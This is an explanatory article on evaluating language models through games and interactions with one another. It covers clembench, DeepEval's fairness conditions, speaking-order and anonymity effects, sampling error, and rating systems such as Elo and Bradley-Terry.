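# Evaluating language models by having them interact with each other

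## What it means to test models on each other

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that produces a reply to whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. Testers usually evaluate a model by asking it questions and grading its answers. In evaluation by interaction, the tester instead gives the model a task with one or more other models, lets them exchange messages until the task ends, and scores the outcome. The task may be a game of chess, a negotiation, a puzzle that two models can only solve together, or a text that one model writes and another edits.

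The approach spread in 2023, once chat models followed written instructions well enough to play a game explained in a prompt. One of the earliest such systems, *clembench* (Chalamalasetti, Götze and colleagues, 2023), was developed by computational linguists at the University of Potsdam and is still in use. It started with five simple games, including the party game Taboo.

### One run of Taboo

In Taboo, one player describes a word without using it or a few closely related words, and the other player guesses it. *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation* (Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues, 2025) shows a run in which Meta's Llama 3.1 405B plays both roles. The target word is "ugly", and the banned words are "displeasing", "despicable" and "unattractive".

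A program called the Game Master runs the game. It first sends the describer the rules, the target, the banned words and a request for a short reply that begins with "CLUE:". The describer describes the target as something "not pleasing to the eye" that often makes a bad impression. After checking this reply, the Game Master sends the guesser the rules for guessing and the clue, but not the target or the banned words. The guesser answers "Eyesore". The Game Master reports the wrong guess to the describer and asks for another clue.

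The guesser has three tries. The score is 100 divided by the number of guesses the pair needed, so "ugly" on the second try would earn 50 points, and three wrong guesses earn nothing. No human judges the exchange, which keeps the scoring consistent but also rather literal. The standard prompt forbids even parts of the banned words, so a human umpire might have objected to "pleasing" when "displeasing" is banned, but the Game Master accepted the clue. It is much stricter about form. If the describer doesn't open with "CLUE:", the game stops and counts as aborted.

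Each copy of Llama here is a participant, and the two roles are describer and guesser. The Game Master is the referee, the program (in other tests, sometimes a model) that passes messages, enforces the rules and ends the task. The number at the end is the payoff, which the pair shares in Taboo, while in a competitive game each participant gets its own. The harness consists of the prompts and the code that looks for "CLUE:" and reads what follows. Taboo doesn't need a judge model, which is a language model that reads the record of a run afterwards and grades the participants. Testers use one when no program can tell good work from bad, such as when the participants give advice.

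In self-play, copies of one model fill every role, but they share no memory of the game. Momentè, Shopnil and colleagues (2026) point out in *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games* that clembench's players never communicate directly and that each role's prompt gives a different view of the same game. In mixed play, different models fill the roles. For example, Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* describes a current leaderboard for which models play chess against one another.

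Mixed play can reveal differences that self-play hides. Chalamalasetti and colleagues paired GPT-4 with the older GPT-3.5, both from OpenAI, in Taboo. With GPT-3.5 describing and GPT-4 guessing, the pair averaged 62.6 points over the games it completed. With the roles swapped, it averaged 93.6, and they concluded that GPT-4 was the better describer. But GPT-4 averaged only 76.2 when it played both roles, and it is unclear why a weaker guesser would help. Aborted games probably explain part of the difference, because the mixed pair with GPT-4 describing completed only 66% of its games, while GPT-4 in self-play completed 95%. If aborted games count as zero, the mixed pair averages about 62 points and GPT-4 in self-play about 72.

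### Fixed questions, user votes and games

Two other kinds of evaluation are far more common. In the first, the tester gives every model the same questions and compares the replies with known answers. Anyone can repeat such a test, and the tester knows what is in it. But each item is usually one question and one reply, and questions that circulate on the web tend to end up in later models' training data.

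The other approach relies on votes by human users. On LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, people type in whatever they want, see replies from competing models and pick the one they prefer. The requests are real, and users can continue the conversation, but the tester cannot control what they ask or run the same test twice.

Schlangen and colleagues argue that games between models combine the control of fixed questions with the back-and-forth of a conversation. Their comparison follows, slightly shortened.

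| | Fixed questions | User votes | Games between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester controls the task | yes | no | yes |
| Others can repeat the test | yes | no | yes |
| Turns per item | one | one or more | one or more |
| Cost of testing a model | fixed | open-ended | fixed |
| Danger that items leak into training data | higher | lower | lower |
| Cost of adding items | higher | open-ended | lower |
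| Danger that models reach the top of the scale | higher | lower | lower |

This comparison comes from people who build the third kind of test. It has no row for resemblance to real use, though they acknowledge in the text that user votes have an advantage there. Few people use a chatbot to play Taboo, and testing without a human in the conversation leaves out the person whose needs the model is supposed to meet.

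In June 2023 the best model on clembench, GPT-4, scored about 59 out of 100. *Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, 2026) reports English scores of 91.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 84.4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The set of games changed in between, so the older and newer scores aren't directly comparable, but a score of 91.8 leaves little room for improvement.

The evidence on leakage is better. In *clembench-2024*, Beyer, Chalamalasetti and colleagues (2024) made new items for all the games and compared the resulting ranking of 19 models with the old one. They used Kendall's tau, which is based on how many pairs of models both rankings put in the same order. It is 1 if all pairs agree, 0 if half do and −1 if none do. The result was 0.71, so about 85% of pairs kept their order. The team had also corrected some of the parsing and scoring rules, so the new items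 may explain only part of the change. Hakimov and colleagues note that a model may still have seen individual target words, or records of earlier games, in training, but add that memorising a word doesn't help a model that cannot follow the feedback over five turns.

### Deep interaction and role switching

The argument for testing models on each other, despite the extra work, is that it can measure two skills that a list of questions measures poorly. One is deep interaction, the use of feedback over many rounds. Li and Li (2023), who proposed the DeepEval framework in *Beyond Static Datasets*, argue that real work involves a lot of deep interaction and that fixed datasets cannot measure it.

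Wordle is an example. The player has six tries to find a five-letter word and learns after each guess which letters are right, which are in the wrong place and which do not occur. In clembench, one model plays and a simple program gives the feedback, so not every game in the collection tests models on each other. In 2023 GPT-4 finished every game in the proper format but scored only 3.67 out of 100. Most models made valid guesses but did not use the feedback to narrow down the next one. GPT-4's score rose to 49.67 when it was given a verbal hint at the start, so it could find the words when it had more than the letter feedback to go on. Each guess could be reasonable on its own, and Chalamalasetti and colleagues saw the failure only when they compared it with earlier guesses. In 2026 Hakimov and colleagues still described Wordle as a game on which every model scores poorly.

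Role switching is the ability to do well in more than one role in the same activity, for instance as a programmer and then as the reviewer of someone else's program. A test that only asks for code doesn't measure reviewing. Self-play exercises both roles but combines them into one score. A pair that averages 50 in Taboo may have a poor describer and an excellent guesser, or the reverse, and Chalamalasetti and colleagues acknowledge that their scores typically don't distinguish the roles. To separate them, a tester has to keep one partner fixed and change the other, as in the pairing of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

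### How clembench works

clembench keeps apart several things that a casual test would run together. There is the game, meaning the rules of Taboo. There is the way the prompts explain those rules to a model, which Schlangen and colleagues call the instantiation. And there is the instance, one particular target word with its banned words. A tester can change any of these and leave the rest alone. New Wordle instances come from a larger word list and new picture grids from a program, while Taboo needs some hand work to find suitable related words. Nobody has to write model answers for any of them, because the rules decide what counts as success.

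The same separation let Hakimov and colleagues extend the games to 30 languages without rewriting them. One model translated the prompts and the Game Master's messages, a model from another company checked the translations, and native speakers reviewed six of the languages. Nine models then played about 108,000 games. Each model was run only once in each language, so small differences between scores mean little.

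Version 2.0 of the benchmark has 14 text games with 817 instances. A separate version, 1.6, has five games with images. A model with 70 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) takes about six hours to play the text games on two data-centre processors. The software package, clemcore, has separate commands for running the games, scoring them and inspecting the results. Adding a simple game can take as little as two or three hours.

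The clemscore combines all results into a single number. For each game, the software calculates the percentage of runs that reached a proper end and the average quality of those runs, from 0 to 100. It averages each figure over all games and multiplies the two averages. In 2023, GPT-4 had an average quality of 61.9 and completed 96% of its games, which gives about 59.5. According to clembench's leaderboard page, *Systematic Evaluation of Chat-Optimized Language Models as Conversational Agents*, the score indicates how well a model follows detailed instructions and simulates goal-directed conversation.

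Completing a game in the required format and playing it well are different abilities, and models can have one without the other. In a game where one participant describes a grid of characters and the other redraws it, GPT-3.5 completed 97.5% of its runs with a quality score of 60, while GPT-4 completed only 77.5% with a score of 89. Chalamalasetti and colleagues examined some of the failures and found that GPT-4 had written several turns' worth of instructions at once, where the harness expected one at a time. Whether to blame the model or a strict parser is a judgment call, though a program that uses a model as a component does need replies in the right form. In other cases the harness is clearly at fault. In the 2026 edition, a few games in a few languages have almost no completed runs, which Hakimov and colleagues attribute to the parsing.

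Readers can check such cases themselves because the project publishes its transcripts, which totaled more than three gigabytes by 2025. Other researchers have also used them, including Momentè and colleagues, who split the transcripts of successful runs by role and trained models on one role at a time. Training on games with grids and maps sometimes improved play in purely verbal games such as Taboo. In several cases, training on one game improved play in a second, but training on the second worsened play in the first. This is a reason to be careful about treating the score for any single game as evidence of a general ability.

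### Who awards the points

clembench scores by rule: a program compares the final state of the game with the goal. That works for Taboo, chess or a grid of characters. For open-ended work a tester can hand the transcript to a judge model, and Beyer and colleagues remark that the tasks of Li and Li depend on one. The participants can also score each other, for example by voting on who contributed most. Each step away from a fixed rule widens the range of possible tasks, and puts more weight on the opinion of a model that may itself be wrong or partial.

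However points are awarded, the comparison may not be fair. Giving every model the same prompts, as clembench does, is an obvious start, but the prompts may still suit some models better than others. In 2023, the clembench team checked that the prompts worked for GPT-3.5 and did not adjust them for any other model. Speaking order, the choice of partner and the number of runs can also favour one participant over another.

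The other question is whether the score is related to what a model does outside the test. Agreement with other evaluations is some initial evidence. In 2024 Beyer and colleagues found a tau of 0.65 between clembench and the user votes of Chatbot Arena, over 30 models, but only 0.39 with HELM, a large collection of fixed-question tests, over 18. So the results of games played without humans agreed more with human users' preferences than with exam results. Hakimov and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2026 with just five models. Agreement was 0.60 with user votes, 0.40 and 0.20 with two sets of hard exam questions, and zero with BrowseComp, a test of models that search the web as agents. They interpret this as a sign that games capture something existing tests miss. But the pattern would look much the same if the games captured something that matters little elsewhere, and with five models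 a tau of zero only means that five of the ten pairs were in the same order. One of the five, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, ranked third in the group in the English games and 91st on LMArena.

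## The formal design of an interaction task and the conditions for a fair one

Whether a contest between models is fair depends on details such as which model sees which message, which one goes first and how many times the contest runs. Li and Li tried to settle such details for all tasks at once with DeepEval, a framework made up of a definition of a task, two conditions for a fair test, a procedure for running the test and two scoring formulas. They tried it in 2023 on GPT-4, ChatGPT, Claude 2 and PaLM. Those models are long out of date, but the framework does not depend on them.

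### The task as a game tree

The definition comes from game theory, where a game tree contains every way a game can go. At the root, nobody has said anything. Every possible opening message starts a branch, every possible reply starts a smaller branch, and a branch stops where the game ends. For example, in idiom solitaire, one of Li and Li's own tasks, two models take turns giving a Chinese idiom that starts with the last character of the previous one. A model loses if it gets the character wrong or gives something that is not an idiom.

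| Part of the definition | Meaning | In idiom solitaire |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | the models under test | the two players |
| Histories | every sequence of messages the rules allow, finished or not | every possible chain of idioms |
| Terminal histories | the histories after which nobody moves | chains that end with a failed reply |
| Move function | for each unfinished history, the participant who moves next | the player who did not give the last idiom |
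| Payoff functions | for each terminal history, a number for each participant | 1 for the winner, 0 for the loser |

The set of histories must also contain every initial part of each history in it. For example, if a chain of six idioms is possible, so is the chain of its first five. The histories therefore form a tree, and each run follows one path from the root to an end point. The tester uses a sample of these paths and their payoffs to estimate each model's ability, which nobody can observe directly.

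In practice, the definition is useful as a checklist. If a tester cannot say who moves next after some exchange, or what each participant earns at the end, the task design is not finished.

### The two conditions and the message pool

Li and Li's fairness condition requires participants to be anonymous, because a model that knows its opponent could exploit that opponent's weaknesses. It also requires messages to reach all participants at the same time, so that each has the same chance to gather information before it decides. Their stableness condition requires the tester to repeat the task in independent runs until the results converge, because language models usually pick their words partly at random and the result of a single run may be due to luck.

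In DeepEval, participants have neutral IDs and never write to each other directly. They write to a message pool, a record that only the referee can read or add to. The referee is itself a language model. A run goes as follows:

1. The referee sends the rules to every participant.
2. A round begins. The referee collects a message from each participant whom the rules allow to speak in this round, and puts the messages in the pool.
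3. Once it has them all, the referee picks out the messages that each participant may see and sends them on.
4. The referee checks whether the task is over. If not, another round begins, up to a fixed maximum.
5. The referee works out the scores from the record in the pool.

It matters most that the referee collects every decision before sending any out in a task like the public goods game. Each model gets 10 coins a round, for five rounds, and decides how many to put into a common pot. The referee multiplies the pot by a fixed factor and shares it equally among all the models, including those that put in nothing. If the referee passed on each decision as it came in, the slowest model would know what all the others had done before making its own decision. The referee has less to hold back in a code review, because the programmer and the reviewer take turns anyway.

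### What the rules measure

Li and Li give two principles for choosing a task. The task should require the skills of a real one, such as translating or reviewing code, and its rules should elicit those skills, because the rules determine what the payoff measures.

The rules of a game can let a model win without the skills the game is meant to test, as the party game Werewolf shows. Two of the eight players are secretly werewolves, who eliminate a villager each night. By day, all the players debate and vote on whom to expel. One villager, the Seer, can learn a player's role each night, and another, the Doctor, can protect a player. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe how they adjusted Werewolf for Google's platform for games between models. Under the standard rules, with Gemini 3 Pro playing all eight players, the villagers won 73.4% of 500 games. The Seer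 only had to reveal its role at once and let the Doctor protect it every night. A model that knew this strategy could do well without persuading anyone or detecting deception.

Forbidding the Doctor to protect itself barely helped balance the game, and the villagers still won 72.4% of games. The team then also stopped the Doctor from protecting the same player two nights in a row, let tied votes eliminate nobody, and rotated the speaking and voting order. These changes lowered the villagers' win rate to 56.7%. The team acknowledges that the exact balance would differ with other models.

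In a symmetric task, all participants have the same role, actions and goal, so they compete directly and their payoffs are comparable. Li and Li recommend such tasks for abilities other than producing text, such as vocabulary. The participants must actually pursue the same goal. Game Arena tells every model playing poker to maximise its expected winnings, because a model could otherwise reasonably play to protect its chips or to entertain, and lower winnings would then not mean that it played badly.

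In an asymmetric task, the participants have different roles, with different actions and goals. Li and Li consider this closer to real work, and for tasks that produce text they propose a writer-editor scheme. One model writes a draft and the other corrects or comments on it. They continue until they agree, which the reviewer in the code review signals by replying only "over". Then the models swap roles and repeat the task, and the tester compares their scores in the same role.

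### Scoring by role

For a symmetric task, a model's score is its mean payoff. If vᵢⱼ is the payoff of model i in run j, and there are M runs, then

θᵢ = (1/M) × Σⱼ vᵢⱼ

For an asymmetric task, each model gets a separate mean for each role. Let sᵢⱼ be the role of model i in run j, and let I(sᵢⱼ = l) be 1 if that role is l and 0 if it isn't. Then

θᵢₗ = Σⱼ I(sᵢⱼ = l) × vᵢⱼ ÷ Σⱼ I(sᵢⱼ = l)

The numerator adds up the model's payoffs in role l, and the denominator counts the runs in which it had that role. Here is a constructed example with two models, A and B, and payoffs from 1 to 10.

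| Run | Writer | Writer's payoff | Editor | Editor's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 9 | B | 6 |
| 2 | A | 9 | B | 7 |
| 3 | B | 7 | A | 4 |
| 4 | B | 6 | A | 4 |

A single pooled average gives A (9 + 9 + 4 + 4)/4 = 6.5 and B (6 + 7 + 7 + 6)/4 = 6.5. Averaged by role, A scores 9 as a writer and 4 as an editor, while B scores 6.5 as both, so A is the better choice for writing and B for editing. The pooled average also depends on how often each model plays each role. If A had written in three of the four runs, with the same score in each role, its average would have been 7.75.

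Scores in different roles are also not comparable. In Li and Li's German–English translation task, every model scored about a point higher as a proofreader than as a translator, but this may only be because the judge model marks proofreaders more generously.

Even when models swap roles, each model's score still depends on its partner. In the example, A and B worked only with each other, so B's editing may have helped raise A's score to 9, and A's editing may have helped lower B's to 6.5. An editor's score also depends on the draft, since a flawless draft leaves nothing to improve. Adding more models only partly solves the problem, because a strong model that never works with a copy of itself has weaker partners, on average, than its rivals do. As in Taboo, the cleaner solution is to use a fixed partner. In this case, a third model would edit for both A and B and then write for both.

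### Simultaneous and hidden moves

Li and Li take their definition from games with perfect information, in which participants move one at a time and each knows everything that has happened so far. Chess and idiom solitaire fit this definition, but their own public goods game does not. All the models choose at once, while the move function allows only one mover. The models also have limited information. In one version of the game, each model learns only its own earnings, and in the other it sees a sorted list of everyone's investments. Taboo doesn't fit either, because the guesser must not see the target word, and neither does poker, because the players' cards are hidden and dealt at random.

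Game theorists have standard ways to handle all of these cases. They treat simultaneous choices as moves made one after another by players who cannot see the earlier ones. They group histories that a player cannot tell apart into one "information set", and the player must have the same options at every history in the set. An extra player called "chance" deals the cards.

DeepEval's procedure already handles most of this, since the referee collects messages from a group of senders and selects what each recipient sees. But the definition doesn't include what information each participant has, and getting that wrong can ruin a test. For Werewolf, Game Arena records this information explicitly in a log. Each vote, message and use of a special ability has an entry that lists who may see it, and the software sends each model only the entries it may see. Testers can also switch between sequential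 and simultaneous voting without changing the rest of the game.

The definition is also limited for tasks that need a judge model. A payoff function assigns exactly one payoff to each finished history, as the rules of chess do for a checkmate, but a judge model may give the same transcript a 7 on one run and an 8 on another.

### Who speaks first

The fairness condition ensures that everyone receives a message at the same time, but it allows participants to speak in turn. If the rules let only one participant speak per round, someone has to go first, even if each message reaches all the others at once.

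Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, measured the effect of speaking order in a debate. Two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model took turns answering a multiple-choice question over four rounds, and the majority of their final answers decided the group's answer. The researchers used ten such combinations of models and 798 questions, and changed only whether the stronger model spoke first or last. Among the questions on which the two sides had disagreed beforehand and the debate settled on one of their answers, the stronger model's answer won 79.8% of the time when it spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last.

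The group's accuracy changed much less, from 68.8% to 66.4%. Speaking order therefore matters more when crediting individual models with the outcome than when scoring only the team.

A game's turn order can favor one player regardless of skill. *LLMs as Agentic Cooperative Players in Multiplayer UNO* (2025) found that the opening player won most often over 10,000 games of the card game UNO in which all players chose their cards at random. The advantage of moving first isn't the same for every model, so a tester can't measure it once and subtract it from every result. *Tracing LLM Reasoning Processes with Strategic Games* (2025) reports that most models' win rates differed by less than five percentage points between moving first and moving second, but Gemini 2 Flash's was 13.2 points higher when it moved first and ChatGPT-4o's was 21.7 points lower.

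It is safer to let every model take every position in the turn order equally often. In Game Arena's chess, for example, each pair of models plays 40 games, and each model plays white in 20 of them. With k players, the tester can either rotate the order, which takes k runs, or use every possible order, which takes k! runs. With four players, rotation takes 4 runs and using every order takes 24. With eight players, the numbers are 8 and 40,320.

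Rotating the speaking order puts each model in each seat once but mostly keeps the same neighbours together. In the orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, model B speaks directly after A three times out of four, and benefits if A tends to give too much away. The orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB also take only four runs, but each model has each seat once and speaks directly after each of the others once. In a game of several rounds this balance is no longer exact, because the last speaker in one round comes just before the first speaker in the next.

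When all the opponents are identical, their order makes no difference, so rotating the challenger through the seats covers every arrangement. *Text Is the Bottleneck* (2026), which tests models at four-player mahjong, includes such a match, against three copies of one program. The challenger plays each of 25 deals four times, once from each seat, for 100 games in all. As a check on the software, a program called Mortal played 32 games against itself. The results were exactly even, at 8, 8, 8 and 8, as they must be when identical players that never act at random rotate through the seats.

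### Neutral names and recognisable styles

An ID such as "Player 2" hides a model's name but not its style, so other models might still recognize it. Choi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, showed models a single reply and asked which of five model families had produced it. Average accuracy was 33.8% for models released before the guesser's training data ended and 14.9% for newer ones. Random guessing would give about 20%.

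Many models recognised more than 90% of the texts from their own family, but a model that always names its own family would get all of those right. The F1 score also penalises false alarms, and is 1 for perfect recognition. On maths problems, GPT models had an F1 score of 0.37 at recognising GPT texts, only slightly higher than if they had answered "GPT" every time.

Newer models are much better at this. In *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, Dietrich (2026) had models from four companies analyse political statements under identical instructions, then removed the models' names from the analyses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the right family for 70.4% of the analyses, compared with 25% for guessing, and for 99.6% after seeing 40 labelled examples. Some texts were easy to identify because of repeated wording, such as GPT-5.2's phrase "not verifiable as stated".

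In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave the models they tested no examples and no list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon each named the right lab for at least 97.5% of the stories, news articles and opinion pieces written by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. GPT-6.1 Sol, also a strong model, did so for only 58.8%. The models were much worse at naming the exact model that wrote a text. Fable 5.2 had the best overall rate, at 10.7%, but it was right about only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026.

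So in a task with long written messages, a participant may well be able to tell which company made its partner, but probably not which version it is. A chess move contains far less evidence. The researchers also asked directly for a guess, and a model that can identify its partner when asked will not necessarily do so during a negotiation, or play differently as a result. Testers can easily check for anonymity by asking each participant, after the last message of a run, who its partner was. If the answers are better than chance, the participants were not anonymous.

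Hiding a participant's style is harder than hiding its name. Dietrich concludes that removing names isn't enough and that complete anonymity would require rewriting the messages. But in a translation task or a negotiation, the wording is part of what the tester wants to measure, and a rewritten message is no longer quite the participant's own. Where the task allows it, restricting messages to a fixed form, such as a number of coins, works better.

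### How many runs are enough

Li and Li don't say how a tester can recognise that results have converged. They treated ten runs as enough for the public goods game. A steady running average isn't evidence of convergence, because each new run has less weight in the average as runs accumulate. After 100 runs, one more changes a success rate by less than a percentage point, however far that rate is from its true value.

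Sampling error is a better guide. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the items of a test as a random draw from all the items it might have contained. If every run ends in success or failure, a success rate of p over n runs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that. With a success rate of 55% over 20 runs, the standard error is √(0.55 × 0.45/20) = 0.111 and the margin is about 22 percentage points, so the data are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 33% to 77%.

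| Runs | 95% margin at a success rate of 55% |
|---|---|
| 10 | ±31 points |
| 20 | ±22 points |
| 100 | ±10 points |
| 400 | ±5 points |
| 1,000 | ±3 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many runs. Suppose a model's true win rate against its rival is 55%. An observed win rate of exactly 55% rules out an even match only after about 380 games. Because the observed rate will often be a little lower than the true one, the tester needs about 780 games to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For payoffs other than success and failure, the standard deviation of the payoffs replaces √(p(1 − p)).

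The formula is unreliable with few runs. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked it on simulated tests with known success rates. Even with 100 items, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The failure is most obvious at the extremes, where 20 wins out of 20 give a margin of error of zero. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which runs from about 84% to 100% in this case.

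A workable stopping rule, then, is to decide how small a difference matters, calculate the number of runs needed to detect it, complete them all and look at the result once. Checking after each run and stopping as soon as one model is clearly ahead could save money, but the 95% guarantee holds only for a number of runs fixed in advance, as *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Each extra look is another chance to mistake luck for a real difference. In simulations for *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026), two ordinary ranking methods had error rates of 3.3% and 3.6% with six equally good models and one planned look, within the usual 5% limit, but they did not stay within that limit under repeated looks.

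A tester takes less risk by stopping once the margin of error is narrow enough, regardless of who is ahead. For success rates near 50%, the margin depends almost entirely on the number of runs, so the tester stops at about the same point whatever the results are. Near 0% or 100%, a tester using the simple formula could stop after a handful of straight losses or wins.

Testers who want to check the results as often as they like can use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are wider than ordinary confidence intervals but simultaneously valid at every check. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses a Bayesian method, in which the reason for stopping doesn't affect the conclusions. This method still requires the items to come from a well-defined population and the model to behave the same way throughout, but an online model can change without notice.

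### The same instances and the same seeds

It also matters what the tester repeats. A thousand runs of Taboo with the word "ugly" would give a very stable score for "ugly" and say little about Taboo. Miller divides the variance of a score into a part that comes from the choice of items and a part that comes from the model's own randomness on each item. With n items and K attempts at each, it is

(variance between items + variance within items/K)/n

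More attempts at each item reduce only the variance within items, whereas adding new items also reduces the variance between them. In his example, with item difficulty spread evenly from impossible to certain, a second attempt at every item cuts the total variance by a third, and unlimited attempts would cut it by only two thirds. A tester with a fixed number of runs should therefore use as many different items as possible, unless items are expensive to make.

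To compare two models, the tester should give both the same items and analyse the difference item by item. Some target words are hard for everyone, and in a paired comparison that shared difficulty cancels out. The variance of the difference between models A and B is

Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

where the covariance, Cov, measures how far the two models find the same items hard. If their scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance, which is worth as much as doubling the number of items. (Miller puts the saving at a third in his worked example, but his own formula gives a half.) *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends paired comparison in general, since it costs nothing extra.

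When the two models play each other, the equivalent is to play every instance twice, with the seats swapped the second time. For poker, Game Arena shuffles the decks in advance and runs each sequence of 100 hands twice, so that each model gets the cards the other had in the first run. Each pair of models plays 10,000 deals twice, for a total of 20,000 hands. Some luck remains because the models bet differently, so the two runs of a sequence don't play out the same way.

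To control computer-generated luck, the tester fixes the seed, the number from which a program derives its random choices. This is harder when many games run in parallel and draw on the same source of random numbers. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (2026), a benchmark for game-playing programs, computes each random number from the game, the moment and the team it is for, so both games of a pair get the same numbers regardless of the order in which the computer runs them.

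Fixing the seed for the cards does not control the model's own randomness. The mahjong test also removed that randomness by always taking the model's most likely output. Miller advises against doing this merely to reduce noise, because it changes the behaviour under test and can backfire. In one of his examples, it triples the variance between items, which repetition cannot reduce.

Finally, the error calculation has to allow for the fact that paired and rotated games are not independent. The 100 mahjong games, for example, come from only 25 deals. In ordinary question sets, Miller found that treating related items as independent could make the standard error look a third of its true size. Rotation may have the opposite effect, because a deal that favours one seat helps the challenger in one game and hurts it in the other three. In either case, the calculation should treat all the games from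 one deal as a single unit. *MARL-BattleGrounds* does this by drawing a random sample of whole pairs of games 5,000 times and recalculating the ratings each time to see how much they vary.

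## How match results become a ranking

A win rate means little without the list of opponents. Suppose model A plays only a weak model, C, and wins 90% of its games. Model B plays only a strong model, D, and wins half of them. D beats C 95% of the time. A has the higher win rate, but B is probably stronger, because it is even with D, and D beats C more often than A does. Testers therefore turn results into ratings, which account for the strength of the opponents.

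### Elo and Bradley-Terry

The Elo system comes from chess. Each player has a rating R, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result. The expected score of player i against player j, with a draw counting as half a win, is

Eᵢⱼ = 1/(1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

A win rate p corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(p/(1 − p)) rating points. For example, a 70% win rate corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(0.7/0.3), or about 147 points. Only differences between ratings affect the expected win rate, so the zero point is arbitrary.

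The original Elo system changes a player's rating after every game by K × (S − E), where S is the actual score, E is the expected score and K is usually 16 or 32. Recent games therefore count for more, which suits human players because their skill changes. Alyahya, Khan and colleagues (2025) point out that a language model's skill is fixed by its weights. Their framework for contests between models, *ZeroSumEval*, therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the same ratings regardless of the order of the games.

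Bradley-Terry assigns each model a positive strength γ and predicts that i beats j with probability

γᵢ/(γᵢ + γⱼ)

Setting R = 400 × log₁₀ γ gives the Elo formula. Here, though, a program fits all the strengths at once, choosing the values that make the whole set of results most likely. Each model's predicted number of wins then equals its actual number. In the opening example, strengths of 1 for C, 9 for A and 19 for both B and D fit the results perfectly. B leads A by 130 points and is predicted to win 68% of games between them, although they have never met.

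Predicting the result between two models requires a chain of games connecting them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of Chatbot Arena, lists this among the rating model's assumptions, along with an unbiased sample of comparisons. If a model has won every game, no finite strength fits it best, so software usually adds a small penalty for extreme strengths or a tiny amount of artificial data.

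### More than two players

The Plackett-Luce model extends the idea to larger games. If the players have strengths λ, player i finishes first with probability

λᵢ/Σⱼ λⱼ

where the sum covers everyone in the game. For second place, the tester removes the winner and applies the same rule to the rest. With strengths of 4, 2, 1 and 1, the strongest player wins half the time, and when it does, the next strongest comes second half the time. Murphy (2026), in *Agent Island*, rates models this way from seven-player games in which only the winner counts.

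*A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026) instead converts the final placings in each match into pairwise results, counting a tie as half a win, and fits a Bradley-Terry model to them. A three-player match yields three results, and the uncertainty calculation treats them as one unit, like games from the same deal.

Plackett-Luce assumes that the ratio between two models' chances of winning stays the same whichever other models are competing. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this assumption in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, using judge models that chose the best of three answers. If the assumption holds, an answer from a near-copy of one model should take votes from both rivals in proportion to their strength. Across all prompts combined, it took votes mostly from the model it resembled, though the effect was weaker within a single prompt.

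### A cycle and a copy

Ratings also assume that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. That assumption fails in the constructed case below, in which each pair plays equally often.

| Model | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average | Average after a copy of B joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 70% | 30% | 50% | 57% |
| B | 30% | – | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| C | 70% | 30% | – | 50% | 43% |

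With three models, all the ratings are equal and every predicted win rate is 50%, which is wrong for every pair. Adding the copy of B gives A a second opponent it usually beats and C a second one it usually loses to. Although none of the models has changed, Bradley-Terry now puts A 35 points above B and C 35 points below B. It predicts that A will beat C 60% of the time, but A loses 70% of those games.

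This can happen without any intent to cheat, since companies release several versions of a model and testers enter them all.

### Cycles in real results

Cycles occur between strong programs. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) describes one among three programs that play the board game Go. One version of AlphaGo beat a second version 70% of the time, the second version beat a program called Zen every time, and Zen beat the first version 60% of the time. Elo ratings fitted to a group of eight programs gave the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings.

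For language models, most of the evidence comes from user votes, and it suggests that cycles have a small effect on results. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analysed 15,001 decisive votes from Chatbot Arena, covering 74 pairs of models. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the results, compared with the roughly 2.5% that noise alone would produce. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that an older set of Arena votes violated several stricter versions of the assumption, but GPT-4 still beat every other model in the selection.

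Bakshi and colleagues analyzed 1.8 million votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley-Terry predicted, and votes between models from the same lab were 1.12 times as decisive. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard. So a single rating seems adequate for ranking chatbots by user votes, but less so for predicting a contest between closely related models. Games in which one strategy counters another could well produce stronger cycles than votes on chatbot answers.

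### How much the field matters

*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes Game Arena's combined leaderboard, which fits one Bradley-Terry rating per model to ten equally weighted games. Between two releases, 16 models joined and eight others got an updated harness. GPT-5.5 did not change, but its rating fell from 310.6 to 283.6, far more than its margin of error of about eight points. The team had fixed the scale so that the 15 unchanged models kept the same average rating, so GPT-5.5 did fall relative to that group. The order of those 15 models was much more stable than their ratings, with only two of 105 pairs changing places.

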